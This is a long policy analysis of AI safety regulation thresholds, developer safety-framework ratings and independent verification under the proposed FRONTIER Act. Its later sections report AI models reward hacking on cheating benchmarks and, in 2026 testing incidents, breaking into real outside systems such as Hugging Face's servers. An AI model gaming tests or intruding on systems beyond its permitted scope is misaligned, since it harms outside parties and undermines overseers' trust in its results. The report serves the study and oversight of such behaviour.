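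Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the thresholds in the proposal Anthropic published in June 2026. A developer needs to meet only one of the two financial tests, so a company with no revenue can still be covered if it spends enough. But the framework has no lower tier, so a lab with no revenue that spends $900 million a year would have no duties.

### Four invented developers

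- A pre-revenue lab has 200 employees and no product. It has spent $12 billion on AI over three years and uses its model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, only internally.
- A subsidiary of a large group has also trained a model above 10²⁶. Over three years it has spent $4.5 billion, evenly spread, and earned $30 million. The rest of the group earns $80 billion a year and has spent another $20 billion on AI over the same period.
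- A small open-weight lab has 90 employees, earns $15 million a year and spends $60 million a year on AI. It trained its model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations.
- An established market leader earns $30 billion a year, has spent $50 billion on AI over three years and trains models above 10²⁶.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-revenue lab | Covered once it offers the model in the EU | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
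| Subsidiary | Covered | Fuller duties, because of the group's revenue | Very large if the group counts, otherwise lowest tier | Covered by its own spending |
| Small open-weight lab | Covered, with lighter terms | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Market leader | Covered | Fuller duties | Very large | Covered |

The pre-revenue lab spends more than the FRONTIER Act requires for its top tier, but it doesn't qualify even for the large tier. It doesn't have to have a framework, hire an auditor, or send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. Since it hasn't released anything, it has no model report to publish. Its only regular duty is to report critical safety incidents. The government could still issue an emergency order against the lab, but it would have little information to base the order on.

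The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so a court might count interest as revenue, and the lab might qualify by accident. If the lab held $2 billion in cash at 4% interest, it would earn $80 million a year.

If the lab launched a product on 1 January and earned $20 million a month, it would pass $50 million in March and count as large on 1 April. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, so the public could have been using the model for six months before the framework appeared. If the lab's revenue levelled off at $1.5 billion a year, it would never reach the very large tier, however much it spent.

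A lab without customers that can spend $12 billion can afford an auditor, and its model can cause harm before release. Thieves can steal the model, and it can do damage during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. One defence of the revenue requirement is that a lab without customers has no users who could misuse its model, but this does not address theft or accidents in testing.

Changing "and" to "or" would make the bill cover the pre-revenue lab, but the revenue figure would then be too low, because a company that trained one model above 10²⁶ operations and earned $17 million a year would count as large. Anthropic's figure of $500 million a year works better with "or". Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that cover well-funded newcomers, but that doesn't weaken the reasons for covering the pre-revenue lab.

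### When a parent company counts

The subsidiary's duties depend almost entirely on whether its parent is counted. On its own, its revenue is too low to trigger the fuller duties in the state laws or to put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier. If the whole group is counted, the three-year totals are about $240 billion in revenue and $24.5 billion in AI spending, well above the thresholds for the very large tier. Without an affiliate rule, any large company could avoid most duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that sells almost nothing to outsiders.

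The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule has a drafting problem. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". A group that owns a subsidiary through a holding company clearly counts, but if it owns the subsidiary directly, a lawyer could argue that there is no intermediary and so no affiliate. A court might well reject that argument as absurd, but Congress could rule it out by adding "directly or" to cover direct control, as California's definition already does.

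The bill also leaves "control" undefined. A cloud company might own 40% of a lab and supply all of its chips, and the lab could still claim to be independent. A minimum standard could sensibly treat any company that provides most of a lab's money or computing power as controlling it, because that company can also pay for safety work.

Modifying somebody else's model can have a similar effect. In Europe, a company that uses more than a third of 10²⁵ operations to modify a model with systemic risk is presumed to become the provider of a new one, according to Pinsent Masons. The AI Office knew of no such case when the Commission published its guidelines. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later modifications, without saying whether the same company must have done both. A start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a downloaded model could therefore be classed as a frontier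 developer. The European rule is clearer, but a cheap modification below its threshold can still be dangerous if it removes a model's safeguards.

### What the EU Code reduces for small firms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, refers to the EU's standard definitions of company size. A small or medium-sized company has fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Small mid-caps, the next size up, have fewer than 750 employees and higher financial limits. Linked companies count toward these limits, so the subsidiary doesn't qualify. But the pre-revenue lab has 200 employees and no turnover, so it could qualify as a small or medium-sized company despite having spent $12 billion, unless its ownership links it to a larger company.

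The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code contains three kinds of relief for these companies:

- They may put less detail in their Model Reports, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary.
- They may use the lighter division of responsibilities under Measure 8.1.
- They may ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation and with monitoring after release, though the Office doesn't have to provide it.

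A recital says small companies may be exempt from some reporting, but none of the Code's commitments includes a full exemption.

The safety work itself is the same for everyone. A small company must assess all four of the Code's specified risks with state-of-the-art tests, and must not proceed if it finds a risk unacceptable. It must aim for security that can withstand attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

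The small open-weight lab is exempt from the security commitment if its model is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it must still do the testing.

There are few reliable public estimates of the cost of complying with the Code, so this is a rough calculation. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If five people spend 20 days on each of the four risks, at $1,500 per person per day, testing costs $600,000, or $1.2 million if outside evaluators do the same amount of work. Six permanent staff for monitoring, security and reporting might cost another $1.8 million a year. The total for one new model a year, excluding computing costs, is $3 million, which is 20% of the small lab's revenue and 0.01% of the market leader's.

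### Does risk depend on size?

The case for equal duties is that if two models give equally good help with making a pathogen, the harm to victims is the same whether the developer has 90 employees or 9,000. Attackers can also choose which model to use, so even one with few users could attract most of them if it had the weakest safeguards. If small developers were exempt, attackers would know to look at their models.

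A developer's size affects some risks. The Code recognises that a risk can grow with a model's reach, and a faulty update to a model with a billion users can do more damage than the same fault in a model with 10,000. This is a reason to ask more of the market leader, such as faster incident response, but not to let a small lab skip a test for biological weapons, especially since the lab cannot recall its weights once they are released.

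The arguments about cost and entry are more persuasive. If $3 million a year stops new companies from training advanced models, a few rich companies will face less competition and have more power over the technology, and their mistakes will affect more people.

But the burden of compliance depends on where the compute threshold lies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then cost about $14 million, and at the American threshold of 10²⁶ about $140 million. Compliance at $3 million would add over 20% to the cost of the smaller run but only about 2% to the larger one. A company that can afford to train above the American threshold can therefore usually afford the safety work, while one just above the European threshold may struggle. This problem will probably get worse in Europe,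 because computing is getting cheaper relative to skilled staff.

Regulators have limited capacity too. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A unit that size would have more than three people per model if it supervised 30 models, but only one for every two if it supervised 200. According to Mondaq, the Office has already sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Checking those summaries is far easier than judging whether a model is safe.

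Checking which developers are covered also takes work. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Developers often disclose too little for outsiders to know how much compute they used, so the research group Epoch AI uses test scores to find models that may have used more than 10²⁵ operations in training. Revenue and spending are easier to check because large companies already have audited accounts.

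### Five to fifteen providers, or many more?

The drafters wrote the Code assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. When it was published in July 2025, they warned that the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, adding criteria other than compute, or announcing that enforcement would focus on risks specific to the frontier.

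A GovAI forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, supports the warning. It estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. But one company can release many models. If each developer had eight, 103 to 306 models would come from about 13 to 38 companies, which is still more than the drafters planned for but much less alarming than hundreds.

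Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In February 2026, the European Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year but set aside work on the other systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The July amendments left the threshold at 10²⁵, according to the Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review".

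Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations would match the American texts and free the small open-weight lab from the systemic-risk duties. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) among the reasons compute thresholds are losing their value. If such methods halved the compute needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. The Commission could respond by lowering the threshold or designating the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must take efficiency into account but may only raise the thresholds. Congress should let them lower the thresholds too.

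A threshold could instead rise with the largest training run so far. GovAI forecasts that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year, which suits a regulator with few staff. But if the largest run reached 10²⁸ operations, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, although it could be just as dangerous as it is now.

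It would be safer to use the moving threshold only to decide which models automatically get a full assessment. Every other model above 10²⁵ could get a short test for the worst dangers, which the AI Office would run for small developers. A worrying result would also trigger the full assessment. The small open-weight lab would then pay for outside evaluators only after such a result, and it would have to wait for their findings before publishing the weights. The requirements for annual audits and separate risk officers could depend on revenue or spending, so the pre-revenue lab would need both before it sold anything.

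## How can unlike developers be compared on one scale?

A small lab and a market leader can both meet a requirement to test models for biological weapons risks, but an authority will still want to know which tests better. Several organisations already compare developers, mostly using what the companies publish. METR lists the features that safety frameworks share. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores frameworks against criteria drawn from other industries. The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade companies on a wider range of evidence. The rankings differ, and a good rank doesn't guarantee that a developer's models behave well.

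### Listing what frameworks share

The latest edition of METR's *Common Elements*, published on 9 December 2025, checks twelve frameworks for nine elements. It quotes the relevant passages side by side without scoring them.

The three companies quoted all count as having capability thresholds, but their thresholds differ widely. Anthropic's policy at the time set one for models that significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make weapons of mass destruction. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, set one for models that help someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model might not reach it if a rival's model already gave the same dangerous help.

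A list like this is fair to companies with different structures, because a company gets credit for an element however the company is organised. But the list is very easy to satisfy. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies whose frameworks cover the security of model weights, yet SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its security measures, because xAI says in its framework only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". An authority could use the list to identify the subjects a framework omits, but not to decide whether the framework is good enough.

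### Scoring frameworks against outside criteria

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapted risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for and how it works out the ways they could cause harm.
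- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and which measurements trigger a response.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends, partly so that a company that barely mentions a subject scores differently from one that ignores it. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, one of them handling governance, and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

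Three of the criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. For full marks, a company would have to state both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company does this. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

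| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
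| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because SaferAI chose an ambitious benchmark. Industries such as nuclear power took decades to develop these practices, and no AI company wrote its framework to meet this benchmark.

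All twelve companies share some gaps. Nine score 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three score no more than 10%. None promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None sets a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get around them. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%.

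The most useful result for a minimum standard may be the gap between typical practice and the best practice on each criterion. In governance, the median company scores 20%, while a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 75%. In risk analysis, the figures are 17% and 39%. SaferAI suggests that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a law could reasonably require much better governance now, but it would have to allow for methods of risk analysis to improve.

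Some of the best practices come from companies under less pressure to carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise to stop at that threshold without giving up much.

SaferAI judged only the frameworks and ignored research papers and reports on individual models, so that large companies wouldn't score higher just for publishing more. This makes the comparison fairer to small developers, but because SaferAI scores what companies write, it gives no credit for strong practices that are undocumented and too much credit to companies that write well but do little. It also can't tell whether a threshold is too high or whether a promised auditor is competent.

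The study has other limits. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no framework to score, so the 18% median covers only companies that had one.

### What happens when the weights change

SaferAI gives its four groups equal weight, but other weights could also be reasonable. If governance counted for 10% and each of the other groups for 30%, Anthropic's score would be 0.3 × (26 + 21 + 41) + 0.1 × 49, or 31.3%.

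| Developer | Equal weights | Governance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3% (1st) | 31.3% (2nd) |
| OpenAI | 33.3% (2nd) | 32.9% (1st) |
| G42 | 24.3% (3rd) | 21.5% (5th) |
| Meta | 21.3% (4th) | 22.5% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5% (5th) | 22.2% (4th) |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and G42 drops two places. If the other three groups keep equal weights, Anthropic leads only when governance has more than about 19% of the total weight. Someone who thinks safeguards won't survive commercial pressure without independent oversight would give governance at least that much, while someone who thinks committees rarely prevent accidents would give it less.

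Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Anthropic outscores Cohere in all four groups, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. An authority that publishes scores should identify these comparisons, because companies will advertise a first place even when they lead by only one percentage point.

Averages are a bigger problem for a minimum standard, because they let a company make up for a serious failing with an unrelated strength. xAI scores 75% for protecting whistleblowers and 0% for securing its model weights. Whistleblower protection is valuable, but it doesn't prevent the weights from being stolen. A minimum standard should therefore set a separate pass mark for each essential function. People can still use overall scores to compare the companies that pass.

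### A criterion that favours one structure

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean technology company, score 90%, Anthropic 25% and Google DeepMind 0%. SaferAI's guidance is fairly flexible, since an audit committee can count and a company gets some credit for any active role its board plays. But the criterion is still structural, and it is harder for a unit of a larger company to meet.

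The criterion is worth 2.5% of the total score. If Google DeepMind also scored 90% on it, its overall score would rise by about 2.3 points, enough to overtake Meta. It could gain those points by describing a committee at its parent company, even if that committee never saw any test results.

Another criterion, also worth 2.5%, covers oversight by a body outside the board. Anthropic scores 75% because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI scores 0%. A company therefore needs both a board committee and an outside body for full marks, even if one of them provides all the necessary oversight. For some other criteria, SaferAI uses the higher score when two approaches achieve the same aim. If it did so here, Anthropic and OpenAI would have almost the same overall score, between 35 and 36%.

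A functional version of the criterion would test whether someone independent can stop an unsafe release. The table splits this into four questions, with answers taken from the frameworks SaferAI scored.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | G42 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework name the reviewer? | Yes, a board committee | Yes, the Trust | Yes, a governance board | No |
| Is the reviewer outside management? | Yes | Yes | No, its members are company officers | Unclear |
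| Does the reviewer see results before each release? | Only on request | Yes | At least every six months | Unclear |
| Can the reviewer stop the release? | Yes | No stated power | Unclear | Unclear |

If each "yes" earned 25 points, OpenAI and Anthropic would both score 75, G42 25 and Google DeepMind 0. Google DeepMind still does badly, but now because it hasn't disclosed who reviews its releases. A minimum standard should require a "yes" to all four questions. To meet it, OpenAI would have to guarantee that its committee sees the results in time, and Anthropic would have to give the Trust, or another independent party, the power to stop a release.

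### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. Its July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

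| Developer | Overall grade | Points out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

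The last two columns show why it helps to look beyond documents. Meta has a published framework and Alibaba doesn't, yet Alibaba has a better grade for "current harms", which covers tests of model behaviour, reported incidents, privacy and military use. Reviewers found that Alibaba's models performed better than expected on safety benchmarks, while they criticised Meta's record on children's safety.

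The panel reached a different order from SaferAI, which put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI attributes such differences to what each rating covers. It says Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, but other ratings also count evidence such as safety research. The two ratings aren't fully independent, because the Institute's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. Their agreement about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

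Expert judgement works well for unusual companies because a reviewer can see that a trust and a board committee serve similar purposes, even if no criterion mentions trusts. The Institute also gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation, so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by American and European disclosure practices. However, outsiders can't reconstruct the result, because reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators within an area and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

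Some indicators also measure cooperation more than safety. Companies get credit for answering the Institute's survey, signing the EU Code and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful company could decline all three, so a legal standard shouldn't include them, though an index can.

### Promises kept, broken and rewritten

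Comparing what companies promised with what they did would test a framework better than judging its wording. The evidence of this kind is mostly individual cases. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's tests and limits), even though its framework promised to share evaluation results. The Institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising Meta.

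Companies seem to change their promises more often than they openly break them. SaferAI compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025 and found that "would" had become "may" throughout. The February draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but under the August version xAI only "may" notify them. The August version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests.

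Google DeepMind made a similar change. One of its thresholds applied to models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which makes it much harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The explanation makes the change easier to judge but doesn't restore the promise, and one of the Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with a durable one.

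A company that deletes a promise can't break it afterwards, so a simple count of kept promises would reward deletion. A fairer score would be based on the promises in force when the company began training a model, and on whether it kept each one, broke it or changed it before release. A change could still be justified, for instance because a threshold turned out to measure the wrong thing, but the company would have to give that reason before anyone knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

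### Testing what the models do

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

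| Developer | SaferAI's framework score | Future of Life Institute's grade | Cheating rate over Gray Swan's 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 16% | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The two companies with the best frameworks also have the models that cheat least. This is encouraging, but four companies are too few to show that better frameworks cause better behaviour. Companies with more money and more safety researchers may do better at both.

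One model's rate also can't represent a whole company, because most developers offer several models. Suppose a company has one model that cheats in 5% of runs and another that cheats in 60%. The company's overall rate would be 10.5% if the first model did 90% of the work, and 54.5% if the second did. For a minimum standard, it makes more sense to require each model to pass than to use an overall rate, because the better model's low rate doesn't help people who use the worse one.

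Small differences deserve less attention. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a 4% cheating rate, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's.

Rankings also depend on the danger being tested. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Google did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both open-weight models, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but iAfrica reports that Gray Swan funds its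 public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's last place also suggests that the partnership didn't bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

An authority comparing open and closed models also has to specify whether it is testing a model alone or with filters. A closed model may come with filters on its developer's servers, while a company that downloads an open-weight model has to add its own. The authority needs results for the model alone, which is what the downloader gets, and for the model with filters, which is what a customer of a finished service gets. Otherwise, it could mistake a difference in how companies release models for a difference in how carefully they train them.

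Even two tests of cheating can give quite different results. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 11%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The Center's Mantas Mazeika said that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating. A fair comparison must therefore also give every model the same instructions.

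Testers can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules prohibit. It uses another AI model to look for cheating in the records, and treats its results as lower bounds because this model may overlook some cases.

### What the testing accidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* describes the break-in as a well-known case of reward hacking. Five months later, an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test. That rate alone doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed much of the problem in its newer models or the test's 25 scenarios leave out the kind of situation that led to the attack.

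Other leading developers had similar accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic said the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It also judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

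In Anthropic's cases, people set up the test environment wrongly, and the models carried on when they should have stopped. A score based on documents would probably have missed both failures. None of SaferAI's 65 criteria specifically covers how a developer isolates its dangerous tests. The closest one concerns plans for responding to incidents, on which Anthropic scored 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. Those scores might give some indication of how well each company would respond to a break-in, but little indication of how likely one was.

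Developers that report accidents, such as break-ins during tests, should also have to report how many of those tests they run and how they search the records for break-ins. Ranking companies by the number of accidents alone would punish those that test most and look hardest. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests and reports four break-ins, while another runs 100 and reports one. The first has more accidents but a rate of 0.04%, compared with 1% for the second. A third developer that never checks its records would report none, however many had occurred.

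An authority could add a functional requirement that applies equally to a start-up and a unit of Google. Before any test of a model's hacking ability, someone outside the team running the test would have to confirm that the model can't reach real systems. Inspectors could check this on an unannounced visit, and the result would be better evidence of the risk of another break-in than anything written in a framework.

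## Who decides whether a developer's own approach is good enough?

An auditor can check whether a developer isolates its dangerous tests as it promised in its framework, but someone also has to judge whether the promise is strong enough. If a company promises to add safeguards once its model lets half of novices complete a difficult laboratory task, an auditor can use the test results to check whether it kept its word, but deciding whether half is too high takes much more expertise.

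From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits that mainly check whether large developers follow their own frameworks. The audits will also cover internal controls, but a company that follows a weak or vague framework could still get a good report.

The FRONTIER Act would require similar audits nationwide. Under the U.S. House text, the auditor reports whether a large developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes any material departures and suggests improvements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The largest developers must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate.

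Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares a compliance audit to a professor quickly checking that a student has answered the question. He compares judging adequacy to working out whether the essay's argument is sound, which takes far longer. He therefore approves of requiring adequacy reviews only from the largest companies. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the June 2026 draft of the bill had instead required large developers to hire one licensed IVO to check both compliance and adequacy.

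Because of that change, no outside verifier would judge whether a medium-sized developer's framework is good enough. This makes the federal minimum requirements for frameworks especially important for these companies. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the requirements and review them every year. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that frameworks must conform to these requirements. But the section of the bill that requires a framework doesn't mention them, and the bill's fines apply only to violations of that section, so a company could argue that nobody can fine it for falling short of the minimum. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill.

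### How the verifiers would work

A verifier, like a panel of experts, can judge whether an unusual structure serves its purpose, so the IVO scheme suits companies with different structures.

An organisation that wants a licence must send the Under Secretary a plan describing the tests, measures and methods it will use and how it will keep them up to date. The plan must also explain how the organisation will recommend corrections and check that developers make them, and give the qualifications of the people who will do the work. To assess the risk from biological weapons, an applicant might propose a trial in which 100 novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help and another 100 attempt them without it. Panels of experts on particular dangers can advise the Under Secretary on whom to license.

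The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves most details to regulations, which must require verifiers to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

Two provisions could stop the scheme from starting. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the verifier assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. If this condition is read literally, no applicant could meet it, because a verifier can only recommend changes. Developers also don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that licence, so an Under Secretary who disliked the scheme could delay it indefinitely.

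Once hired, the verifier assesses the developer continuously, including its internal use of models. The developer must provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. It can impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier has to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Reports are due at least every six months, and each one starts a short timetable:

| Time after the report | What must happen |
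|---|---|
| Same day | The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report simultaneously |
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the verifier how it has responded or will respond to the recommended corrections |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| Within 30 days | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publishes the report with redactions |

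Simultaneous delivery means a developer can't keep a bad report to itself, as Boeing did with its test pilot's slow reaction in the 737 MAX simulator. The public gets less information than officials do, because the bill clearly requires the report to be published but not the verifier's later opinion on the developer's response.

The verifier doesn't have to approve new models before release. If a new ability or a major change invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that it does. But the testing needed to reach that conclusion could take weeks, and by then the developer may have published the weights. A better rule would require the verifier's opinion before any release of open weights.

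### After a model fails

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Breaking an order can cost a company $10 million a day. But the Secretary only has to consider the referral, and the bill doesn't require an explanation if the Secretary does nothing.

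The bill is weaker when a model fails the verifier's assessment without posing an imminent danger. It allows fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or misses a report, but lists none for failing the assessment or rejecting a correction. A developer could apparently reply that it plans to do nothing, receive an opinion that this is inadequate, and keep selling the model until the next report six months later. The published findings might embarrass the company and help injured people sue it.

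Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has advocated independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. The bill may already give the government more power to act early than it seems to, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Any serious risk that exists today is arguably present, even if no attack is about to happen. A court might well reject this reading, since it would leave the word "imminent" with almost no effect. It would be clearer to let the Under Secretary set a deadline for a correction, perhaps 60 days, and fine a developer that misses it.

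Verifiers can lose their licences for reasons including misleading plans, obsolete methods and lost independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke a licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The verifier can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't carry out.

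This gives verifiers a good reason to look hard for problems, but also to recommend far too many corrections. A verifier that lists 200 corrections is more likely to have covered whatever later goes wrong, but the developer then has to guess which ten matter. The regulations could require verifiers to rank their recommendations and identify those that a model must meet to pass.

Catastrophes are also too rare to expose most bad verifiers. Suppose a verifier approves five developers, each with a 1% chance that its models will cause a catastrophe in the next year, when it should have accepted no more than 0.1% for each. If the risks are independent, there is about a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens that year and the verifier looks competent. The Under Secretary would need to find the mistake another way, such as by ordering a new assessment to check the verifier's findings, which the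 bill allows at any time.

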